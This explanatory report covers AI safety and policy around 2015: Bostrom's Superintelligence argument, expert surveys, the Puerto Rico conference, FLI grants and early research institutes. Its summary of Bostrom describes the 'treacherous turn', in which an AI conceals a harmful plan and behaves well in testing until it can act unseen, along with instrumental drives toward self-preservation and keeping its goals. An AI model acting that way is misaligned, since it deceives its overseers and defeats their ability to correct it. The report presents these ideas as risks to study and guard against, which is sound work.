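# AI safety policy in 2015: the institutions involved and how a policy community formed

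## AI safety and AI policy at the start of 2015

AI safety is work to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend and not cause serious harm. AI policy means making decisions about AI in governments, companies and other bodies, and analysing those decisions. At the start of 2015, very few people in either field worked on advanced AI, meaning AI much more capable than that year's systems, including AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. Even two years later, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with such systems. The rest concerned AI already in use or close to it, such as driverless cars and drones.

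*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) uses the phrase "societal decision-making" so that readers don't take "policy" to mean only the work of ministries and parliaments, since many of the people who make decisions about AI hold no public office. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 and set up an AI ethics board at the same time, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That was a policy decision in Brundage's sense, as are researchers' choices about what to publish or withhold.

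AI strategy is the study of the largest questions behind policy: whether few or many groups should hold advanced AI, how to avoid a race to build it, and which research problems should come first. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) separated misalignment risks, where an AI system fails to do what people want, from strategic risks, which come from how powerful actors respond to advanced AI. Safety focuses on the first kind and strategy on the second. For example, a system could obey its owner perfectly and still contribute to a war. "AI governance" later became the common name for policy and strategy together.

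An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments mostly learn to regulate from accidents, as when a factory fire leads to changes in the fire code. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that leaves no one able to change the rules, so anyone who takes such a risk seriously has a reason to work on it early, with little evidence to go on.

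### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In July 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the fullest case yet for treating advanced AI as an existential risk. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (Brundage, 2015) went through the book's argument chapter by chapter and called the book by far the best work on the subject to date.

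It starts from speed. Digital minds have advantages that brains lack: people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. As long as human developers supply the effort, optimisation power grows only as fast as they add people and money. Past a crossover point the system does most of the improving itself, so each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next. Growth then becomes exponential if recalcitrance holds steady, but stays slow if recalcitrance climbs fast enough. Bostrom thought a fast or medium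 "takeoff" more likely than a slow one, partly because a small project can easily buy far more computing power. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes a passage in which he allows that the first such machine might already need a supercomputer too expensive to scale up.

If the takeoff is fast, one project could pull far enough ahead of all others to dominate the world. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. What happens next depends on the system's goals, about which he makes two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals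 will tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

Together, these lead to loss of control. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. To do so, it turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Another imagined system manages a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Both systems act without malice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made the same point about optimisation in a comment that GiveWell also quotes: "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He explained that when a system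 optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom argues that engineers might not notice a bad goal in testing because of what he calls the "treacherous turn". He describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, and every test looks better than the last. At some level of ability, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably. If it cannot yet get away with that, it has a reason to hide the idea until it can. Good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore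 weak evidence about behaviour after release, and it is weakest for the most capable systems.

Critics mostly disputed how quickly machine intelligence would grow. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills and that innovation in them is spread across the world, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology's progress, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit machine intelligence, as it may have limited brains. Brundage, who collected these objections, thought that settling them would require a much better theory of intelligence than the field had.

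None of the three addresses the claims about goals. But they make those claims less frightening, because slow progress across many projects would give people time to find and correct a badly specified goal.

### What AI could do in 2015, and what experts expected

The systems of the day were far from any of this, though they did a few narrow things very well. In February 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a program that sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with an error rate of 4.94%. An error means that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The same team's error rate in the 2014 competition was 8.06%, and *Deep Image* (2015) gives the human rate as 5.1%. That month DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as a professional games tester across 49 games.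 Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used the game Breakout to describe the task. The player has only the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score, and no prior knowledge of how a ball bounces. Neither program could do the other's task or an office job.

In 2015, people who wanted expert opinion about the future of AI usually turned to one survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the answers of four groups questioned in 2012 and 2013. To avoid arguments about "human-level" intelligence, the survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives each group's median year for a 50% chance of such a machine, median probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, and mean probability that the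 long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | Year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
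| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Across all groups, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom give a 31% chance that things turn out badly, which combines "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

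The pooled numbers should be read with care because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members believe in aiming directly at human-level machines. About two-thirds of all replies came from conferences that the two authors had organised or hosted. Among the most-cited authors alone, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 21%. Coefficient Giving, the funder then called Open Philanthropy, gave this group the most weight, partly because citation counts are an objective way to choose whom to ask. The averages also exclude respondents who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% mark.

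Some people refused to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that it was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to see whether sceptics were staying away. Three answered and gave no sign of expecting later dates, but three replies are too few to settle the question. The two said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to offer a well-founded forecast.

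By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The public warnings

Most people who heard about the risk in 2014 heard about it from celebrities. On 1 May, the physicist Stephen Hawking published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also distinguished AI's short-term impact, which depends on who controls it, from its long-term impact, which depends on whether anyone can control it. This maps fairly well onto the distinction between strategy and safety.

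Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at national and international level. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported both remarks. Musk had already invested in the AI company Vicarious. He had also joined the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) some months earlier, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

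On 2 December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) contrasted this with the view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected humans to stay in charge for a good while. Bill Gates also voiced concern about AI in January 2015.

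The warnings drew a great deal of attention, but much of it did not address the argument behind them. Brundage complained of newspaper pieces that claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, even though Bostrom accepts that highly intelligent systems may be decades away and argues for research now because the problem is hard. The warnings also gave officials little to act on. Musk, for example, wanted oversight but did not name an agency or propose a rule.

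### Open Philanthropy's account of the risks

Open Philanthropy, a prospective funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a more careful statement in August 2015. This was *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the report whose notes include Russell's comment. Open Philanthropy called it a "shallow investigation", a brief look to help decide whether the subject deserved more work.

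Open Philanthropy's report largely follows Bostrom and Russell on loss of control. The report explains that the worry is that a very intelligent machine would forcefully pursue the exact, flawed goal its makers gave it, not, as is often assumed, that it would misunderstand them. Open Philanthropy also listed reasons for doubt that Bostrom's critics had mostly not discussed. The scenario requires an agent, meaning a system that considers possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and picks the best. Useful AI tools that do none of this might come first and change the situation. Progress through the range of human ability might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of strong human players to beating all of them.

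The other class of risk was misuse. Governments could use AI to sift surveillance data or mount cyberattacks. Later, a state might automate the management and strategy of its military, and a rival that anticipated this could react in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy agreed that such risks had received "less analysis and debate" than loss of control, although they seemed potentially as important. This gap mattered for policy because better engineering might solve a good part of the control problem but does little to stop a government from deliberately building a dangerous system.

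Open Philanthropy thought the largest risks from AI were probably at least a couple of decades away and that nearly every detail was uncertain. It still concluded that the stakes were high enough to justify preparing for plausible risks. It listed five groups already working on them: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

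A policy community consists of people who produce and use policy analysis on a subject and who know and respond to one another's work. Five bodies do not amount to such a community. Its members have to meet, and they need paid positions at institutes that will support work on a speculative subject for years. They need to understand both the technology and how decisions are made. They also need proposals definite enough to argue about, and Brundage found few in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom urges AI projects to collaborate, for instance, but does not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Finally, some officials must be willing to listen. The meeting came first, in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015.

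## The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the first grants

### The conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that began work in 2014, held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had also helped to found FLI and CSER, provided part of the funding. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme and a group photograph with 79 names in its caption.

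Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI, including all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell. By contrast, most of the well-known warnings of 2014 had come from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, then still run from within GiveWell, had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists hardly engaged with the arguments. It paused that inquiry when it heard about the conference, which it attended.

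FLI admitted no journalists and held the meeting under Chatham House rules, which it took to mean that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It wanted candid discussion, and the rule probably helped, because an employee of Google or Microsoft could speculate about superintelligence without worrying that the press would report it. Because of these restrictions, the public record consists mostly of a timetable and the slides that speakers chose to release, and outsiders cannot check how far the participants agreed.

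Two of the four main sessions, each about three hours long, were on policy. The economics session covered how to gain from AI while limiting the damage to the labour market. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that its speakers included Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey, and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who presented research with Carl Frey on automation and employment. Robin Hanson, one of Bostrom's critics, sat on the panel. The lawyers spoke on the last morning, when David Vladeck of Georgetown University gave a talk, and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, joined the discussion.

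The organisers gave the lawyers a problem about self-driving cars. If the cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, the makers could face 16,000 lawsuits from the families of those who still died. They would get no credit for the lives saved, because the people whom the cars had saved would never know it. Liability law could therefore hold back a technology that saves lives, and someone would have to work out a better rule.

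Superintelligence had its own session, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, but the programme lists no lawyer or economist for that session. The law session was about cars, weapons and financial systems. The people who knew about rules and the people who worried about advanced AI therefore attended the same three-day conference but were mostly on different panels. The programme also lists no one from a government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, seems to have noticed the gap. He wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) that the legal and economic questions needed policymakers as well as researchers, and that the public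 should have a say.

### The open letter and the research priorities

The conference led to an open letter drafted by Russell, Max Tegmark of FLI and Daniel Dewey of FHI. The full text is in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January. By then just over 70 people had signed, including the three DeepMind founders, Norvig, Horvitz of Microsoft, Hawking, Musk and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers. FHI later counted more than 5,000 signatures.

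The open letter was mild. Its drafters observed that AI had begun to move from the laboratory into products, that small improvements were now worth large sums, and that this was attracting more investment. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that AI systems do what people want. They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or regulation, and they asked nothing of any government. The press still covered the letter widely. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed the BBC, the Financial Times and WIRED among more than a dozen outlets that covered it.

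It is hard to know what a signature on the letter meant, because almost anyone in the field could agree with it. In its August 2015 report on AI risks, Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signatories believed that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. If they did, their support was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question. GiveWell counted that as a reason for concern too, because it would mean that the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so.

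Open Philanthropy's argument deserves some suspicion because it leads to more worry whether or not the signers had considered the risk. The two cases support different conclusions, though. A considered signature is evidence about the risk, while an unconsidered one is evidence only that experts had not looked into it, which is a reason to fund research. Open Philanthropy also left out researchers who had thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because they wanted better work on driverless cars or privacy. The letter was general enough that they could sign it without having to disclaim anything.

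The research priorities document attached to the letter was more specific and covered law, ethics and economics as well as computer science. Article 36, a British weapons policy non-profit, noted in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* that the priorities included autonomous weapons and how people could keep meaningful control over them. In a passage that GiveWell quotes, the document also describes research on superintelligent machines and rapid self-improvement as potentially valuable for keeping reliable control in the long term.

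FLI sent grant applicants to the document for examples of suitable research and gave a shorter list of its own in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). On law and ethics, the list asks:

- how the law should handle liability for autonomous systems, and whether some of these systems must remain under meaningful human control;
- whether governments should ban some categories of autonomous weapon;
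- how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property, and whether national standards should settle such trade-offs;
- how far people can and should keep their privacy as AI gets better at interpreting camera footage, phone calls, emails and shopping habits.

Under economics, FLI listed labour market forecasts and policies, and how a society with little employment could flourish. Apart from that last topic, a lawyer or economist with no interest in superintelligence could have worked on nearly all of this. FLI put its questions about policy for more advanced AI in the call's terms for research centres.

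### Musk's gift and the call for proposals

Musk announced in mid-January that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said of the open letter's signatories, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. He agreed with them, so he was committing the money. Their signatures had helped to raise more than MIRI and FHI together spent in several years.

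FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January. In the first wave, it would distribute about $6 million to researchers at universities and other non-profits, for projects of up to three years. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its 2015 abilities. It also wanted to fund research that conventional funders would reject as too speculative or too long-term. FLI wrote that a good candidate for its programme would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation, and vice versa.

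FLI offered two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for a small group working on one research problem. Center grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for setting up a new research center, and were offered only for AI policy, including forecasting. FLI expected very roughly half of the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education, but the final split would depend on the applications.

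FLI asked would-be centres three questions. The first was which AI policies are worth studying. FLI suggested sorting them by level (global, national or within an organisation), strictness (from mandatory regulation to industry guidelines) and target (software, hardware, projects or individuals). The second was how to judge a policy. Possible criteria included whether anyone could verify and enforce compliance, how much the policy would reduce risk, whether it would stifle desirable technology, whether governments or companies would adopt it, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed. The third was which policies best meet those criteria. FLI expected this question to take up most of a centre's work, because the answer depends on a detailed forecast of how AI would develop under each policy.

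Predicting a policy's effects is the hard part. Sorting policies and choosing criteria takes careful thought, but nobody in 2015 had a dependable way to make those predictions. Suppose someone proposed that governments make companies register very large computing clusters, which would be a national, mandatory policy aimed at hardware. It might be easy to verify, since a large cluster is difficult to hide, but hard to get adopted, since each government might fear that its rivals would not follow. To decide whether it beats a voluntary guideline, an analyst would have to predict whether companies would move their clusters abroad, split them up or find ways to need less computing power.

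Still, the call gave policy researchers a way to turn general aims into proposals that people could compare, something Brundage had found missing from *Superintelligence*.

### The review and a second funder

Applicants had 38 days to submit an initial proposal, which had to explain a project in 300 to 500 words or a centre in 500 to 1,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives the deadline as 1 March. On 30 March, FLI (2015) announced that it had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. This was more than sixteen times the money on offer. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to send full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for centres, by 17 May.

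The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept its reviewers' names confidential, as scientific funders usually do. Its FAQ for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors. Applicants did not need academic posts or publications. Reviewers rated proposals by expected benefit per dollar, and a panel met in late June to make the final choices.

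By then a second funder was involved. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the initial proposals with help from Dario Amodei, and that they concluded $6 million would leave a number of promising projects unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

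The extra money was necessary partly because Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that he would raise the cap. FLI also had to pay out his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted roughly the same amount each year, but some projects lasted only one or two years. If $300,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the remaining projects would need only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 unspent. Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction. Lempel also helped to rework the budgets of about ten projects, and many applicants who had asked for one or two years of funding agreed to spread it over a longer period.

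Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 winning projects had fallen below the funding cutoff before the grant, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Amodei, who joined the review panel, may have had as much influence as the money. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

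### The awards

On 1 July, FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. Its later page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the total as $6.5 million. Thirty-two awards were for research projects, four for conferences and education, and one for a centre. Thirteen of the lead recipients appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. Most of the projects were technical. Russell's, for example, was about how an AI system could learn what people want by observing their behaviour.

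Eight awards were clearly for policy or strategy. FLI's announcement lists the amounts for Bostrom, Wallach and Vardi. Revathi Kumar's 2016 profiles for FLI, *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, *AI Researcher Michael Webb* and *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, give the amounts for four more. Grace reported the amount of her own award in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015).

| Lead recipient | Subject | Amount |
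|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Liability and regulation for autonomous systems | $116,974 |
| Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Risk analysis of paths to superintelligence | $100,000 |
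| Michael Webb, Stanford | Taxes and subsidies on the way to an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Washington summit on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasts of human-level AI and its effects | $49,310 |
| Total | | $2,228,520 |

The total is about 32% of $7 million, close to the 35% that FLI had expected to spend on policy, law, ethics and economics combined. But two-thirds of it went to one centre through Bostrom's grant, and the other policy awards come to only about 10% of the round. The 32% is also a rough figure that could be too high or too low. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's grant as for "policy and technical research", so not all of it belongs in the sum. But the table also leaves out some borderline projects, such as Michael Wooldridge's code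 of ethics for AI researchers and Michael Wellman's study of how trading programs could destabilise financial markets, which was meant to inform regulation.

These were large sums for the institutes. GiveWell put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million in 2015, and the centre's grant equalled half of that each year for three years. Grace, who received one of the smaller awards, expected it and $8,700 from FHI to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

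The smaller projects varied considerably in how far ahead they looked. Roff wanted to find out what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. Governments had adopted the phrase at the United Nations without defining it. She planned a public database of semi-autonomous weapons, and Article 36 was to take her results to diplomats. She described the issue as pressing now rather than a problem for the distant future. Asaro's project asked who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not have predicted. A court cannot hold the system responsible because it is not a legal person, and blaming the makers may be unfair. Asaro promised a book with recommendations for regulators.

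Webb wanted to calculate which path of taxes and subsidies would leave society best off as machines replace more workers. The state then has to tax the remaining productive people more heavily to support everyone else, but higher taxes discourage the effort that technological progress depends on.

Baum's project was the most direct attempt to analyse policy for superintelligence. He proposed to use fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it. By assigning a probability to each event, an analyst can estimate the probability of the accident and how much a policy would reduce it, such as a government requirement that developers build in certain safety measures. The method works well for machines whose parts have known failure rates, but nobody had such rates for the steps that lead to superintelligence. Baum would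 have to rely on estimates, and his results could be no more reliable than those estimates.

Vardi's summit, planned for spring 2017, was to take place in Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come. Apart from Roff's arrangement with Article 36, it was the clearest attempt in the grant round to bring research directly to officials.

### What went wrong

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the quality of the applications and the panel's decisions, but it also published an account of what had gone badly. FLI had run the competition with volunteers on a tight schedule, and some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. FLI capped university overheads at 15% of a grant, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions.

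FLI's guidance on the size of grants was a more serious fault. After the first round, it told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although it had earlier given $100,000 as roughly the bottom of the range for a project. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, because a long proposal was a lot of work for so little money. These applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the neural-network method behind that year's image and Atari programs. In hindsight the gap was unfortunate, because the most capable systems built since then are also based on deep learning.

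FLI was Open Philanthropy's partner in choosing projects but was also asking it for money, which gave FLI a reason to make the applications look good. Before the second round, FLI passed on an estimate, based on a poll of reviewers, of how many strong proposals it had. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They blamed themselves for a separate misunderstanding about when FLI would announce the grant, and disclosed personal and professional ties to several applicants. They also saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, but on balance expected the grant to reduce that risk.

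Two years later, Open Philanthropy had some further doubts. Many of the projects had budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. It had also become more concerned that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. FLI had anticipated this problem and told applicants that it would not fund such "fishing for money", or renew any such grant it made by mistake.

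Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects among the winners and thought it would probably not have funded them itself, whereas it picked out 13 other projects as especially useful or promising. It had reviewed the six only briefly, though, and had little confidence in this judgement. It also thought that some of the six would probably have gone ahead without the competition. As Open Philanthropy understood it, an official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for putting language like FLI's into one of the agency's own calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the official's approach was directly related to the grant round.

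### How much money the field had

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), published on the website of the effective altruism movement, contains the best estimate of total spending in these years. Farquhar estimated that organisations spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Two institutes, FHI and MIRI, spent almost all of the 2014 total. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

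Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the proportion. He tried to count money in the year recipients spent it, not the year funders announced it. This matters for the FLI grants because universities take months to pass money on to researchers. He assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. By this estimate, the competition did not contribute to the doubling in 2015, which came mostly from growth at MIRI and the first safety work at AI companies. The grants accounted for more than $2 million of the 2016 total.

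The company figures are the weakest part of the spending estimates. Farquhar asked researchers how much time they and others spent on safety, then multiplied by a rough cost of $300,000 per person. When someone moved from a non-profit to DeepMind or OpenAI, a new AI company, estimated spending on that person could therefore rise about tenfold even if their work stayed the same. Several key researchers made such a move in 2016, so the field probably grew less than estimated spending did.

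Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, while total spending doubled. If the strategy projects among the FLI grants are included, his budget figures show a rise of about 60%, from $0.93 million to $1.5 million. Even so, strategy's share of the total fell from a little under half in 2014 to less than a quarter in 2016. Farquhar thought this was probably because people knew less about how to train someone for non-technical work, and he suggested a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy.

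These totals do not cover all AI policy, because Farquhar deliberately excluded near-term policy. He also excluded technical work on topics such as verification when the people doing it did not consider themselves part of AI safety. His budgets do not include the grants to Asaro, Roff and Vardi, although all three came from the FLI competition. He noted that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term policy but had not yet produced much.

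## The research institutes active in 2015

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five groups working on the risks of advanced AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, and the Global Priorities Project in Oxford belong with them because they tried to advise governments on such risks. Most of the seven were smaller than their names suggest, and some shared staff.

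| Institute | Started | Size around 2015 | Policy work touching on advanced AI by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | About £700,000 a year in 2013 | Joint policy brief; chapter for the British government's chief scientist |
| Global Priorities Project, Oxford | 2014 | One full-time researcher and part of several others' time | Joint policy brief; meetings with British officials |
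| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | First postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2015 | Joint policy brief; an event at a London think tank |
| GCRI, United States | 2011 | One full-time employee, no office | Risk analysis, with most of its outreach on nuclear weapons |
| MIRI, Berkeley | 2000 | $1.58 million raised in 2015; six researchers by December | A few historical and strategic reports |
| FLI, Boston | 2014 | $2.9 million spent in 2015, mostly on grants; nearly all volunteers | Open letters; grants to other people |
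| One Hundred Year Study, Stanford | 2014 | No published figure | None until 2016 |

### The institutes that wrote policy analysis

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the technology author James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives an insider's history. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement and sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. AI became central after 2009, when one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

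Only part of even the £700,000 budget went to AI. The reinsurance company Amlin gave FHI £900,000 between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Spread evenly over that period, the grant would be about a third of a budget that size. According to Sandberg's breakdown, Oxford's Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin and private donors supplied 20% each. These shares seem to leave out the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in FLI's 2015 competition.

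FHI's main policy document of the period was a brief from September 2014, Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). Its seven authors came mostly from FHI, CSER and the Global Priorities Project. They covered four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. To persuade officials that prevention was worth paying for, they put a price on it. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a 3% discount rate, all future output is worth

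$$\frac{\$70\ \text{trillion}}{0.03} \approx \$2{,}300\ \text{trillion},$$

which they rounded down to $2,000 trillion. They assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe within the century and supposed that it would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is then $20 trillion, or $200 billion for each year of the century.

The 10% estimate is the weak point. It came from a poll of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks that FHI organised in Oxford, and people who attend such a conference probably worry more than most. But even at a 0.1% chance, the same calculation gives $2 billion a year, hundreds of times what anyone was spending on AI safety.

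The proposals were modest by comparison. The brief described many of the risks as too poorly understood for policies against specific outcomes, so it proposed measures that would help with all four technologies. A government could commission an independent review, like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, or add these risks to its official risk register. It could also set up a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and require institutes doing dangerous research to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents.

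At least the last of these would have been hard to do. Baum (2015), GCRI's executive director, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had tried to interest insurers in covering global catastrophes and was fairly sure it could not be done. Insurers would also have struggled to price AI accidents because they had no past claims to work from.

The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, also in Oxford, went furthest in taking ideas to officials. By its own account, it began in January 2014 with three-quarters of one researcher's time. Sebastian Farquhar, who went on to estimate the field's spending, joined full time a year later. A little over a third of the project's work was on policy, and the rest was on how to choose between ways of doing good. Its policy work may therefore have amounted to less than one full-time person, though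 others helped. When it appealed for funds, it still had to raise £21,000 of its £217,000 budget for 2016 (Global Priorities Project, 2016).

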